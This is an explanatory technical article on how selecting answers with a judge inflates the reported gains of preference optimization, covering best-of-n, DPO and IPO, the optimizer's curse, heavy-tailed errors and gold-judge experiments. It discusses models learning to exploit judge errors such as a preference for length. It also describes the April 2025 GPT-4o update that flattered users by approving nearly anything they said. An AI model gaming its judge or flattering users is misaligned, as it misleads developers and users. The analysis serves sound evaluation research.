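# How selection strength inflates estimated preference gains in online and offline alignment

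## Preference optimization, judges and the gain that gets reported

Preference optimization is a late stage in training a language model. Developers take a model that can already follow instructions and train it further on comparisons between answers, so that it gives the preferred kind more often. In a simple version, a team might sample 16 answers to each prompt from its starting model, score them with a judge (another model that rates answers), and train the starting model to imitate the highest-scoring answer. On new prompts, the same judge then picks the better of two answers, one from the trained model and one from the starting model. If it picks the trained model's answer 80% of the time, the team reports an 80% win rate.

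The model changed and the judge prefers the result, but it is unclear how much of the 80% reflects better quality. An answer can rank first of 16 because it is the best or because the judge overrated it, and usually it is some of both. Training on top-scored answers teaches the model whatever made them score well, including the judge's errors. If the judge overrates long answers, the model learns to write long ones, and the judge overrates those again in the final comparison. Testing on new prompts doesn't remove this bias, because the judge overrates long answers there too.

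When the judge used for selection also measures the gain, readers cannot tell from the reported number alone whether it is inflated. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the language-model judge that supplies the training reward also scores the held-out examples, and those scores support the choice of checkpoint. The paper states that it does not yet have independent human-agreement or cross-judge measurements. But a suspicion of inflation can be wrong. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a judge from a different provider rescored 12 held-out tasks and found a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges.

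### Preference data and judges

One item of preference data consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for which answer won. People can supply the labels, but they are slow and expensive, so teams often use a judge instead. Some judges are reward models, which are language models with an output layer altered to return a single number for each answer. Developers usually fit them to labelled pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 at $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points means 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and a score means little without the starting model's score for comparison. Other judges are general-purpose language models prompted to grade an answer or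 choose between two.

Part of a judge's error changes each time it scores the same answer (per-call noise), and part stays the same (persistent judge error). *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of judges for agents that operate computers, reports evidence of both. Rerunning one judge on identical input with ordinary random sampling flipped 6–9% of its verdicts. The best judges also tended to fail on the same hard cases, so a majority vote of the top three beat the single best judge by only about a point. Repeated scoring averages out per-call noise but doesn't remove a bias toward longer answers, which a second judge may well share.

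### Training on pairs

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward model and then trains the language model to maximize the reward minus a penalty for straying from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence. To estimate the divergence, one samples answers from the trained model, divides each answer's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, takes the logarithm and averages the results. The divergence is zero if the models are identical. A value of 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) means that the trained model's answers are typically about six times as likely under it as under the starting model.

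The KL penalty helps keep the model among answers that the reward model can score accurately. KL divergence also measures how hard a procedure has optimized, but it is a poor way to compare different procedures. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning results in far more KL divergence than picking the best of several samples, and they advised against using it to compare how hard the two methods optimize.

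Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did away with the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the language model directly on pairs, and its loss depends on one quantity:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ the losing one, $\pi$ the probability under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the starting model. The value of $h$ is zero at the start and grows as training makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. DPO minimizes $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, where $\beta$ controls how strongly the model is kept close to the starting model. This loss keeps falling as long as $h$ grows.

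A close relative, IPO, comes from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Its loss for one pair is

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The loss penalizes the model for moving the winner ahead of the loser by more or less than a fixed target. With $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5, so training pushes the model to multiply the winner's odds against the loser by $e^5$, about 150. A larger $\tau$ lowers the target and keeps the model closer to where it started.

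IPO uses a fixed target because DPO has none. If one answer beats another every time in the data, DPO pushes the loser's probability toward zero whatever the value of $\beta$. In a small dataset, an answer can easily win every comparison even if people would prefer it only 80% of the time. Neither loss contains a term for how reliable a label is. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order to the label, so when the judge is wrong and the model is right, the wrong label gets more weight than a correct one would.

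### Best-of-n and win rate

Best-of-n means sampling n answers and keeping the one the judge scores highest. In the opening example, n is 16. A team can use best-of-n to answer users directly, without any training, or can train a model to imitate its output. The win rate is the chance that a judge prefers the new model's answer to a baseline's. Ties count as half a win, so a model scores 50% against itself.

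Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that best-of-n can beat the starting model at most n/(n+1) of the time when the same judge selects and evaluates the answers. If we draw 17 answers from the starting model, give 16 to best-of-16 and keep one as the baseline, the highest-scored answer is equally likely to be any of the 17. Best-of-16 therefore has it 16 times out of 17, or about 94% of the time. This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the answers, so best-of-16 would also win about 94% of the time under a judge that assigned every answer a fixed random number, even though human readers would see no improvement.

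The same paper corrects a formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n−1)/n, which gives 1.84 nats for n = 16. Earlier work treated the formula as exact, but it is an upper bound. The true divergence can be much lower when the model has few likely answers, as with a question about the capital of France.

Win rates also depend on the opponent. AlpacaEval 2, a widely used set of 805 questions with a language-model judge, compares every model with one fixed reference model. The gain is therefore the trained model's win rate minus the starting model's win rate against the same reference, so a win rate of 50% doesn't mean "no gain".

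### Online and offline training

DPO and IPO can each run offline or online. In offline training, the answers and their labels come from a dataset fixed before training begins. In online training, the current model writes new answers during training and a judge labels them. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss for both, so that the two differed only in where the answers came from. The online version of IPO came from Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. They worried that a model trained on a fixed dataset can reach a low loss on the recorded pairs and still drift toward bad answers that the dataset doesn't cover. Tang and colleagues found that online training performed better, though a fair comparison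 takes some care.

Offline alignment can select much harder on a judge's scores, per choice, than online alignment. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular way to build an offline dataset. The model generates n answers per prompt, a reward model scores them, and DPO trains on the highest-scored answer as the winner and the lowest-scored as the loser. Five samples is usual, and Xiao and colleagues went up to 200. Online IPO, by contrast, draws two answers and takes the better one.

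An offline dataset can also involve hardly any judging. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the offline DPO data behind Olmo 3, an open language model. In about half of the data, 125,000 pairs, the winner comes from a 32-billion-parameter model and the loser from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, on the assumption that the bigger model writes better. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the winners and losers among responses from a pool of 23 models.

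*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that high contrast between winner and loser was critical for DPO to improve the model, which gives developers a reason to want extreme pairs. But when Xiao and colleagues paired the best response with the worst and raised n from 5 to 200, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse on AlpacaEval 2. A loser scoring about two standard deviations below the mean worked better than the lowest-scoring one.

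### Four places where the judge selects

Selection strength (how hard a procedure favours high scores) therefore has to come from the details of a project. A judge's scores can decide things in four places:

1. Among answers to one prompt. The judge scores n candidates and the team keeps the best.
2. In building pairs. The judge picks a winner and a loser, so its errors enter at both ends. The winner is probably overrated and the loser underrated.
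3. Among checkpoints and settings. A training run saves many versions of the model, the team tries several learning rates and penalties, and the version with the best judged score survives. For their offline runs, Tang and colleagues varied three learning rates, three penalty strengths and two training lengths. Each score here averages over many prompts, which removes most of the per-call noise. A version that has leaned further into the judge's persistent errors can still come out ahead.
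4. Across training rounds. The trained model writes the next batch of answers, the same judge scores them, and the cycle repeats from a model that has already absorbed some of the judge's errors. Online training does this in very short rounds. At 4,000 steps of 32 pairs each, the standard online run of Tang and colleagues had its judge label 128,000 pairs.

One project can do all four with a single judge, and "best of 16" in its write-up would describe only the choice among answers. Teams do not have to select this way. In *Lecture 9* of a course on post-training, Lambert notes that the Olmo 3 developers released a checkpoint with better mathematics, coding and reasoning scores rather than the ones that did best on judge-scored chat benchmarks.

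### Overstatement and overoptimization

The judged gain is the improvement over the starting model as a judge measures it. The true gain is the improvement in whatever the judge is meant to measure, usually human preference. The overstatement is the judged gain minus the true gain. If the judge in the opening example gives 80% and a large panel of people would give 65%, the judged gain is 30 points above an even 50%, and the true gain and the overstatement are 15 points each.

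Selection may not account for all of the inflation. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared judges' win rates with human labels for existing models and found that GPT-4o-mini consistently overestimated Claude 4 Opus's win rate. Selection adds to any such bias the judge already has.

Measuring the true gain takes a lot of human labelling, so controlled experiments often replace people with a stronger model, called the gold judge. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. They trained weaker judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons it had labelled, then optimized answers against the weaker judges alone. They had scores from both kinds of judge throughout optimization, so they could measure the gap between predicted and actual reward.

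They were mainly after a different phenomenon, overoptimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime where raising the judge's score strictly lowers true quality. Overstatement doesn't require that. Gao and colleagues work through the case where a judge's score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two vary equally, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality, however hard one selects. Quality never falls, and the reported gain is still twice the true one. (Their measured curves did eventually turn down, so the judges in the experiment had worse faults than well-behaved noise.)

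Chat benchmarks seem to show the milder problem. Lambert observes that preference tuning reliably raises scores on AlpacaEval and similar judge-scored tests, but that the gains do not carry over proportionally to real use or to Arena, where the public votes between answers. Those scores can mislead even if the models did not get worse. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 looks more like overoptimization. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model approved of nearly anything a user said. It did well on offline benchmarks, and users in A/B tests preferred it. OpenAI withdrew it three days after release.

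A remedy for overoptimization may not reduce the overstatement in the reported gain, and can even increase it. A team that stops training exactly when true quality peaks avoids overoptimization, but the judge's score for that checkpoint can still be too high. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, adding a KL penalty raised the weaker judge's score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so the gap between them widened. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

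## How to calculate the overstatement that selection produces

A judge whose errors average out to zero can still overstate the gain, because a team that keeps the answer with the highest score will tend to keep one that the judge overrated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

### Unbiased estimates and a biased winner

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, an analyst estimates the values of three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is unbiased, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of one. But the analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, and the highest of three such draws averages 0.85. Since the option is worth zero, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. It rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

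The effect doesn't depend on the normal distribution. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves this by comparing the chosen option with the truly best one. The best option's true value is at least as high as the chosen option's, and the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's. So the chosen option's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as the best option's error. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

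Expected disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, since there is no better option to find. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. The 2006 paper gave 0.22, and Ben-Haim's notes repeat that figure, but *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) attributes it to an error in the simulation. With true values of −2, 0 and 2, the correct figure is 0.21, where the paper had 0.05. Expected disappointment shrinks as the options grow further apart, but much more slowly than the original table suggested.

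The overstatement also depends on whether the errors are correlated, because only errors that differ from answer to answer contribute to it. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say one point. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst overestimates the chosen option by half a point on average. If both estimates are always too high or too low together, choosing between them adds no bias. Similarly, a judge that scores every answer one point too low doesn't bias the estimated gain, because it lowers the scores of the starting model and the trained model equally.

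Machine learning papers often call this effect the winner's curse, a term from auctions. When several oil companies bid for a tract that is worth the same to all of them, the company with the most optimistic estimate tends to win. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* traces the idea to three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who argued in 1971 that oil companies had earned low returns on offshore leases because they ignored what winning implied about their estimates. Thaler (1988) separates two versions of the curse. The winner either pays more than the tract is worth or, in the milder version, gets a tract worth less than its expert had estimated.

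The milder version of the winner's curse is close to the optimizer's curse, except that bidders in an auction have rivals. Each bidder sees only their own estimate and has to guess the others. A team that picks the best of 16 answers sees all 16 scores and pays no more for a higher-scoring answer. If the team also knows how reliable the scores are, it can calculate the overstatement.

### The Gaussian case

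Write the judge's score for an answer as

$$s = q + b + e$$

where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $b$ the persistent judge error and $e$ the per-call noise. Measure each from its average among the starting model's answers to the same prompt, and assume that all three are independent and normally distributed. The variance of the score is then the sum of the three variances, and the reliability $h$ is the share that comes from quality:

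$$S^2 = \sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2, \qquad h = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{S^2}$$

The judged gain of best-of-n is the average highest score among n samples, $S \cdot k(n)$, where $k(n)$ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Statistical tables give $k(n)$ as 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64. The common shortcut $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ is accurate only for very large n. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that it gives 1.67 for n = 4.

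The true gain depends on how good an answer is, on average, if it received a given score. The covariance between quality and score is $\sigma_q^2$, because the two kinds of error are unrelated to quality. Dividing by the variance of the score gives a slope of $h$. With normal distributions the relationship is a straight line, so an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average $2h$ points better than average. Best-of-n chooses by the scores alone, so the same line holds for the winner:

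$$\text{judged gain} = S\,k(n), \qquad \text{true gain} = h\,S\,k(n), \qquad \text{overstatement} = (1-h)\,S\,k(n)$$

Hu and Tang prove a version of this for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the best-scoring rewrite.

The running example is a judge whose scores have a variance of 1 from quality, 0.5 from persistent error and 0.5 from per-call noise. For this judge, $S$ is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and $h$ is 0.5. One point is one standard deviation of true quality among the starting model's answers.

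| Candidates (n) | Judged gain | Gain when the same judge rescores the winner | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.09 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 2.49 | 1.66 |

As in the equal-variance case from Gao and colleagues, the judged gain is twice the true gain in every row. The overstatement grows from 0.73 points with 4 candidates to 1.66 with 64 because the same ratio applies to a larger gain. Quality also keeps rising, but by less with each fourfold increase in candidates. It rises by 0.52 points from 4 to 16 candidates and by 0.41 from 16 to 64.

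The ratio also applies to training with a KL penalty, which ideally reweights the starting model's answers by an exponential function of their scores. If the scores are normally distributed, this raises the average score by $S\sqrt{2K}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence in nats, and raises quality by $h$ times as much. Real reinforcement learning falls well short of this ideal. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves a limit of the same form: if quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, no policy at divergence $K$ can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Best-of-n with a perfect judge comes close to this limit. For n = 16, the usual formula gives a divergence of 1.84 nats and therefore a limit of 1.92 standard deviations, while the actual gain is 1.77.

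Selection also inflates the margins of preference pairs. If a team samples five answers and pairs the best-scored with the worst-scored, the judged margin averages $2S\,k(5)$, which is 3.29 points in the running example, while the true margin averages 1.64. Pairing two random answers, as online IPO does, gives a judged margin of 1.60 and a true margin of 0.80. Stronger selection therefore overstates the margin by more points, but it can also make the labels more accurate. The judge picks the worse answer as the winner in about 8% of the best-worst pairs, compared with 25% of the random pairs.

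Win rates don't follow the ratio. In the running example, the selecting judge would prefer its best-of-16 answer to a fresh one 94% of the time. A reader who could always tell which answer was better would prefer it 83% of the time. A reader whose errors were as large as the judge's but unrelated to them would prefer it 74% of the time, because random mistakes pull win rates toward 50%. So when a human panel reports a lower win rate than a judge, some of the difference may come from the panel's own random mistakes.

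### What rescoring removes and what training keeps

The middle column of the table shows what happens if the team sends the winning answer back to the same judge. The second call draws new per-call noise, which averages zero, but repeats the persistent error. On average the score drops to $(\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2)/S^2$ of its first value, or 75% here. With 16 candidates, the winner's first score of 2.50 consists of 1.25 points of quality, 0.62 of persistent error and 0.62 of lucky noise, and rescoring removes only the lucky noise, on average. From the size of the drop, the team can work out how much per-call noise the judge has, but not how much persistent error.

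Per-call noise is large enough to matter. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict for that pair, and the rate exceeded 20% for 28% of the questions. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, so answers that differ clearly should produce fewer reversals. But the top candidates in best-of-n also tend to have similar scores, so a little noise is enough to change which one ranks first.

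Some errors can be either persistent or per-call noise, depending on how a team runs the comparisons. One of Yagubyan's judges, GPT-4o-mini, favoured whichever answer came first, which won the majority on 72% of the questions. This bias is persistent and inflates every comparison if the team always lists the trained model's answer first, but it becomes per-call noise and averages out if the team randomizes the order.

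Setting the judge's temperature to zero has the opposite effect. Yagubyan found that it made verdicts more consistent, though not completely, and a consistent verdict can still be wrong. A typical reward model has no sampling step, so it gives the same answer the same score each time. All of its error is persistent, and rescoring with the same model removes none of it.

Averaging many calls before choosing is better than rescoring afterwards because it improves the choice itself. In the running example, averaging would remove the 0.5 of per-call variance and raise $h$ from 0.5 to 0.67. With 16 candidates, the judged gain would fall from 2.50 to 2.16 and the true gain would rise from 1.25 to 1.44. The remaining overstatement would be 0.72 points, slightly more than the 0.62 left after rescoring, because selection favors the judge's persistent errors more strongly when there is less noise.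 *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of language models as essay graders, found such errors. Each judge was highly consistent with itself but erred in its own direction, so "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

The two kinds of error also have different effects when a model is trained on the winners. Persistent error usually comes from something the model can copy, such as length. The model can't learn per-call noise, because an answer that won through a lucky call reads like any other answer of its quality.

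If imitation were perfect, a model trained on best-of-16 winners would have a judged gain of 1.87 on new prompts and a true gain of 1.25. The gain of 2.50 would appear only in the training data's scores, so a team that reported it as the model's gain would be including luck that the model did not learn.

A trained model never imitates perfectly, and it may pick up less of the quality than of the error, since length is easier to copy than correctness. A model that picked up all of the persistent error and half of the quality would have a judged gain of 1.25, of which 0.62 was real. A model can also pick up less of the error than of the quality, because some persistent errors are quirks of a single answer that don't generalize to new ones. The formula is therefore a reasonable first guess for a trained model, while for best-of-n it follows exactly from the assumptions.

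### Keeping a candidate only if it beats the current one

Best-of-n always keeps one of its candidates. Many other procedures keep a new version only if it scores higher than the current one, as when a team saves a new checkpoint whenever the judged score improves. This rule adds a second round of selection, even though it sounds cautious.

Hu and Tang give a case with a single candidate, where no choice among candidates can cause bias. The candidate is truly worse than the current version by an amount $e$, and the measurement error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $e$. Over all such candidates the error averages zero. The team accepts the candidate only if the error is larger than $e$, which happens 16% of the time, and the mean error among accepted candidates is

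$$e\,\frac{\varphi(1)}{1-\Phi(1)} \approx 1.53e$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. An accepted candidate appears to gain about half of $e$ when it has really lost $e$.

Trying more candidates raises the chance of accepting a harmful one. If four candidates are all harmful by $e$ and their errors are independent, at least one scores higher than the current version 50% of the time. With 16 candidates, this rises to 94%. Every acceptance then lowers quality but is logged as an improvement. This case is plausible, since most rewrites after the first did harm in Hu and Tang's runs.

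Every candidate is compared with the same score for the current version, so if that version scored badly by chance, all the candidates look better. This doesn't change which candidate ranks first, but it can get a harmful one accepted. Such shared errors would average out if there were no acceptance rule and the test questions were fresh each time.

### Heavy tails

The fixed ratio between judged and true gain depends on the normal distribution, particularly on how rare its extreme values are. A distribution has heavy tails if the chance of exceeding a high value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When two independent quantities of this kind have a very large sum, it is usually because one of them is extreme. If a judge's errors have heavy tails and true quality doesn't, the highest scores come almost entirely from error.

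Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyze what happens to average quality when one keeps only answers that score above a threshold and then raises the threshold. If the error is independent of quality and its tails are light enough, the average quality of the remaining answers keeps rising without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper bound. If the error has sufficiently heavy tails, average quality eventually falls back to where it was before any selection, even though the judged gain keeps growing.

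A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. A model can give ordinary answers nearly all the time and, very occasionally, one that is scored far too high by mistake. Because these answers are rare, the KL divergence stays low, but their enormous scores raise the average. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, some policy always achieves an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence near zero.

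They also checked whether real reward models look like this, and the two they tested mostly don't. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 outputs of a Llama chat model were close to normal. A search for token sequences with extreme scores also found nothing useful to an optimizer. Mixing the best sequence into 1% of a model's answers would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is somewhat reassuring for a team using a similar reward model, but the test measured scores rather than errors. Kwa and colleagues' favourable result requires errors to be independent of quality, and they think real errors probably aren't.

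### Misspecified judges

The standard way to protect against selection bias is to split the data. In preference optimization, a team could train one judge on half of the preference labels and use it to select answers, then train a second judge on the other half and use it to measure the gain. If the judges' errors came only from which labels happened to fall in each half, the second judge's errors would be unrelated to the first's, and its estimate would be unbiased.

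*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how this fails when the model behind the estimates has the wrong form. In its example, an outcome depends on a single setting between 0 and 1. The outcome rises in a straight line to a peak at 0.99, then drops to zero at 1. An analyst with unlimited data fits a straight line through the origin, which fits very well almost everywhere. Because the fitted line keeps rising, the analyst chooses a setting of 1 and expects 99.5% of the peak value, but the real outcome is zero. Splitting the data doesn't help, because both halves produce the same line.

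A judge that had learned from data with few overlong answers that longer answers are better would overrate overlong answers, and so would a second judge trained on the other half of that data. Splitting the data gives the second judge a new draw of the part of $b$ that comes from the particular sample of labels, but it doesn't remove the part that both judges share.

A more flexible model doesn't necessarily help. Developers restrain flexible models to prevent overfitting, which pulls their estimates toward zero where data are sparse. Bastani and colleagues construct a second example in which that pull alone produces an arbitrarily large false gain. They also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using artificial data in which no assignment could beat a random one. A standard method from the literature still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates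 for real programmes range from 22% to 75%. Those gains may be partly or wholly real, but the simulation shows that the method can produce estimates of this size even when there is no real gain.

Refugee planners can't see how someone would have fared in another city, so they need a model to estimate it. Language-model developers mostly avoid this problem because they can generate the new answer and ask people about it, without relying on a judge's predictions.

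Limited training data sets a ceiling as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves that, in its Gaussian model, the true gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons available for training the judge and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about answers that never appeared in them, so choosing one of those is no better than choosing at random. In experiments with judges trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true gain at any n up to 8,192 grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as the theory predicts. The formula $h\,S\,k(n)$ has no such ceiling, so it will overstate the true gain if a team pushes n far enough.

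### Is a disappointed optimizer still better off?

The overstatement is arguably harmless. The team in the running example expected 2.50 points and got 1.25, but it would have got nothing by picking an answer at random. Gelman (2026) similarly argues in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse makes the estimate over-optimistic but doesn't mean that the optimizer decides badly. A judge that ranked the answers without scoring them would choose the same winner and produce no inflated number.

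In the Gaussian case, true quality rises with every increase in n, and multiplying all the scores by $h$ leaves their order unchanged. The overstatement still matters when comparing two projects. Suppose one team uses the judge from the running example with 64 candidates and reports a gain of 3.31. Another uses a judge with a reliability of 0.9 and 16 candidates, and reports 1.86. The true gains are 1.66 and 1.68. Someone choosing by the reported gains would pick the first project and generate four times as many samples for about the same quality.

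The objection also assumes that the judge is equally reliable for every option. A comment on the LessWrong essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is correctly labeled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels are off by a random amount of up to 19 either way, and the highest is 60. Someone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50. Something similar can happen if a team scores some checkpoints on far fewer prompts than others, because those checkpoints have noisier scores and are more likely to come out on top by luck.

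With heavy-tailed errors, selection can do no better than choosing at random, and a keep-if-better rule can do worse when most candidates are harmful. Selection can also do damage when the judge's errors depend on quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates an exact case with five possible outputs. The starting model's average true reward is 0.31. Best-of-n first raises it to 0.68, because the judge is right about most of the outputs. But the judge gives its highest score to a bad output with a true reward of 0.10. As n grows toward 4,096, best-of-n picks that output more often, and true reward falls well below 0.31. With a second judge that favours a different bad output, selection does harm from the beginning. In both cases the judge's score rises throughout, so a team that watches only that score would not notice the harm.

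## How to measure judged and true gain as selection gets stronger

In the Gaussian case, true gain is a fixed share of judged gain at every selection strength. Testing this requires measuring both gains at many selection strengths. Gao and colleagues made that affordable by using a gold judge instead of people.

### The gold-judge experiment

The experiment has four steps:

1. Sample pairs of answers from the starting model and have the gold judge label the better answer in each pair.
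2. Train a weaker judge on those labels.
3. Select answers with the weaker judge alone, or train a model against it, with increasing strength.
4. Score the results with both judges, and subtract the starting model's average score from each.

In the original version, the starting model had 1.2 billion parameters, and the gold judge always labelled the answer it scored higher as the winner. The labels therefore had no noise, and the weaker judges' mistakes came from their limited size and data.

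One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, a small judge chose "A sponge". With 100, it chose an answer about tornadoes. The small judge's score for its choice rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold judge's score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 candidates, the small judge chose an answer about potholes. The gold judge rated this answer 0.55, above the sponge, which shows that a gold judge can also be wrong. Because results for a single prompt vary this much, the experiment averages over many prompts.

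A team can score one large pool of $N$ answers, sort them by the weaker judge's score, and reuse the pool for every $n$ up to $N$. The answer in position $i$, counting from the bottom, ranks highest in a random subset of $n$ answers with probability $\binom{i-1}{n-1}/\binom{N}{n}$. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities and adding them up gives the expected true quality of best-of-$n$.

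The two judges also need a common unit. Gao and colleagues rescaled each weaker judge so that its predicted preferences best matched the gold judge's probabilities. This should shrink an unreliable judge's scores and so hide some of their overstatement. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* divides each judge's scores by their own standard deviation, which also narrows the gap. For the running example's judge, with a reliability of 0.5, best-of-16 would then give a judged gain of 1.77 and a true gain of 1.25. The ratio of true to judged gain would be 0.71, the square root of the reliability, rather than the 0.5 found without rescaling. Rescaling changes this ratio by the same factor at every selection strength, so these experiments can still show whether the ratio stays constant.

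### KL divergence as a scale of selection strength

Most of these experiments plot the gains against KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the usual formula is

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ selection from the starting model can be calculated from ranks alone. Let $u$ be the share of the starting model's answers that score below the chosen one. Then $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for a randomly chosen answer and has density $n u^{n-1}$ for the best of $n$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density under best-of-$n$ selection, $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. Since $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/n$, this equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

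| n | KL (nats) | √KL | Judged gain (standard deviations of the score) | Judged gain ÷ √KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.77 | 1.30 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 2.34 | 1.32 |

The last column barely changes, so with normally distributed scores the judged gain is almost linear in √KL. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that no training algorithm can make the gain grow faster than in proportion to √KL if the scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

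The formula is exact if no two answers share a score and the scores have a continuous distribution, which requires infinitely many possible answers. A language model has finitely many, so the formula is only an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues show that it is too high by at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability of the most likely answer. For long answers, which almost never repeat, the error is usually negligible. But if a model has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows with n.

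KL divergence is not a fair way to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning in practice doesn't reach the best policy that a given divergence allows. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-n comes close to that policy in an idealized limit. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, the divergence of reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while that of best-of-n grows only with log n.

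Reinforcement learning can reach a much larger divergence than best-of-n. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-judge experiment with open models. Best-of-12,500 reached 8.4 nats, while some of their reinforcement-learning runs passed 150. They calculated the two divergences differently, which may explain some of the gap, but by the formula, best-of-n would need a 66-digit number of candidates to reach 150 nats.

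KL divergence is an imperfect measure of selection strength. A model can drift in ways unrelated to the judge, which adds divergence without adding selection, and a small change targeted at what the judge rewards can add selection with little divergence. KL divergence also misses selection among checkpoints, since picking the best-scoring of 20 similar ones adds to the overstatement of the gain without moving the model further from where it started.

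Gao and colleagues suggest the weaker judge's score as an alternative scale, since both methods optimize it. On that scale, their best-of-n and reinforcement-learning curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger judged gain to match the true gain of best-of-n, but its true gain eventually peaked higher.

### The curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning

In the original experiment, the true gain rose, peaked and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, Gao and colleagues fitted

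$$\text{best-of-n: } d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ is how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ is how quickly that improvement fades. Their values differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the origin, because its slope there is infinite.

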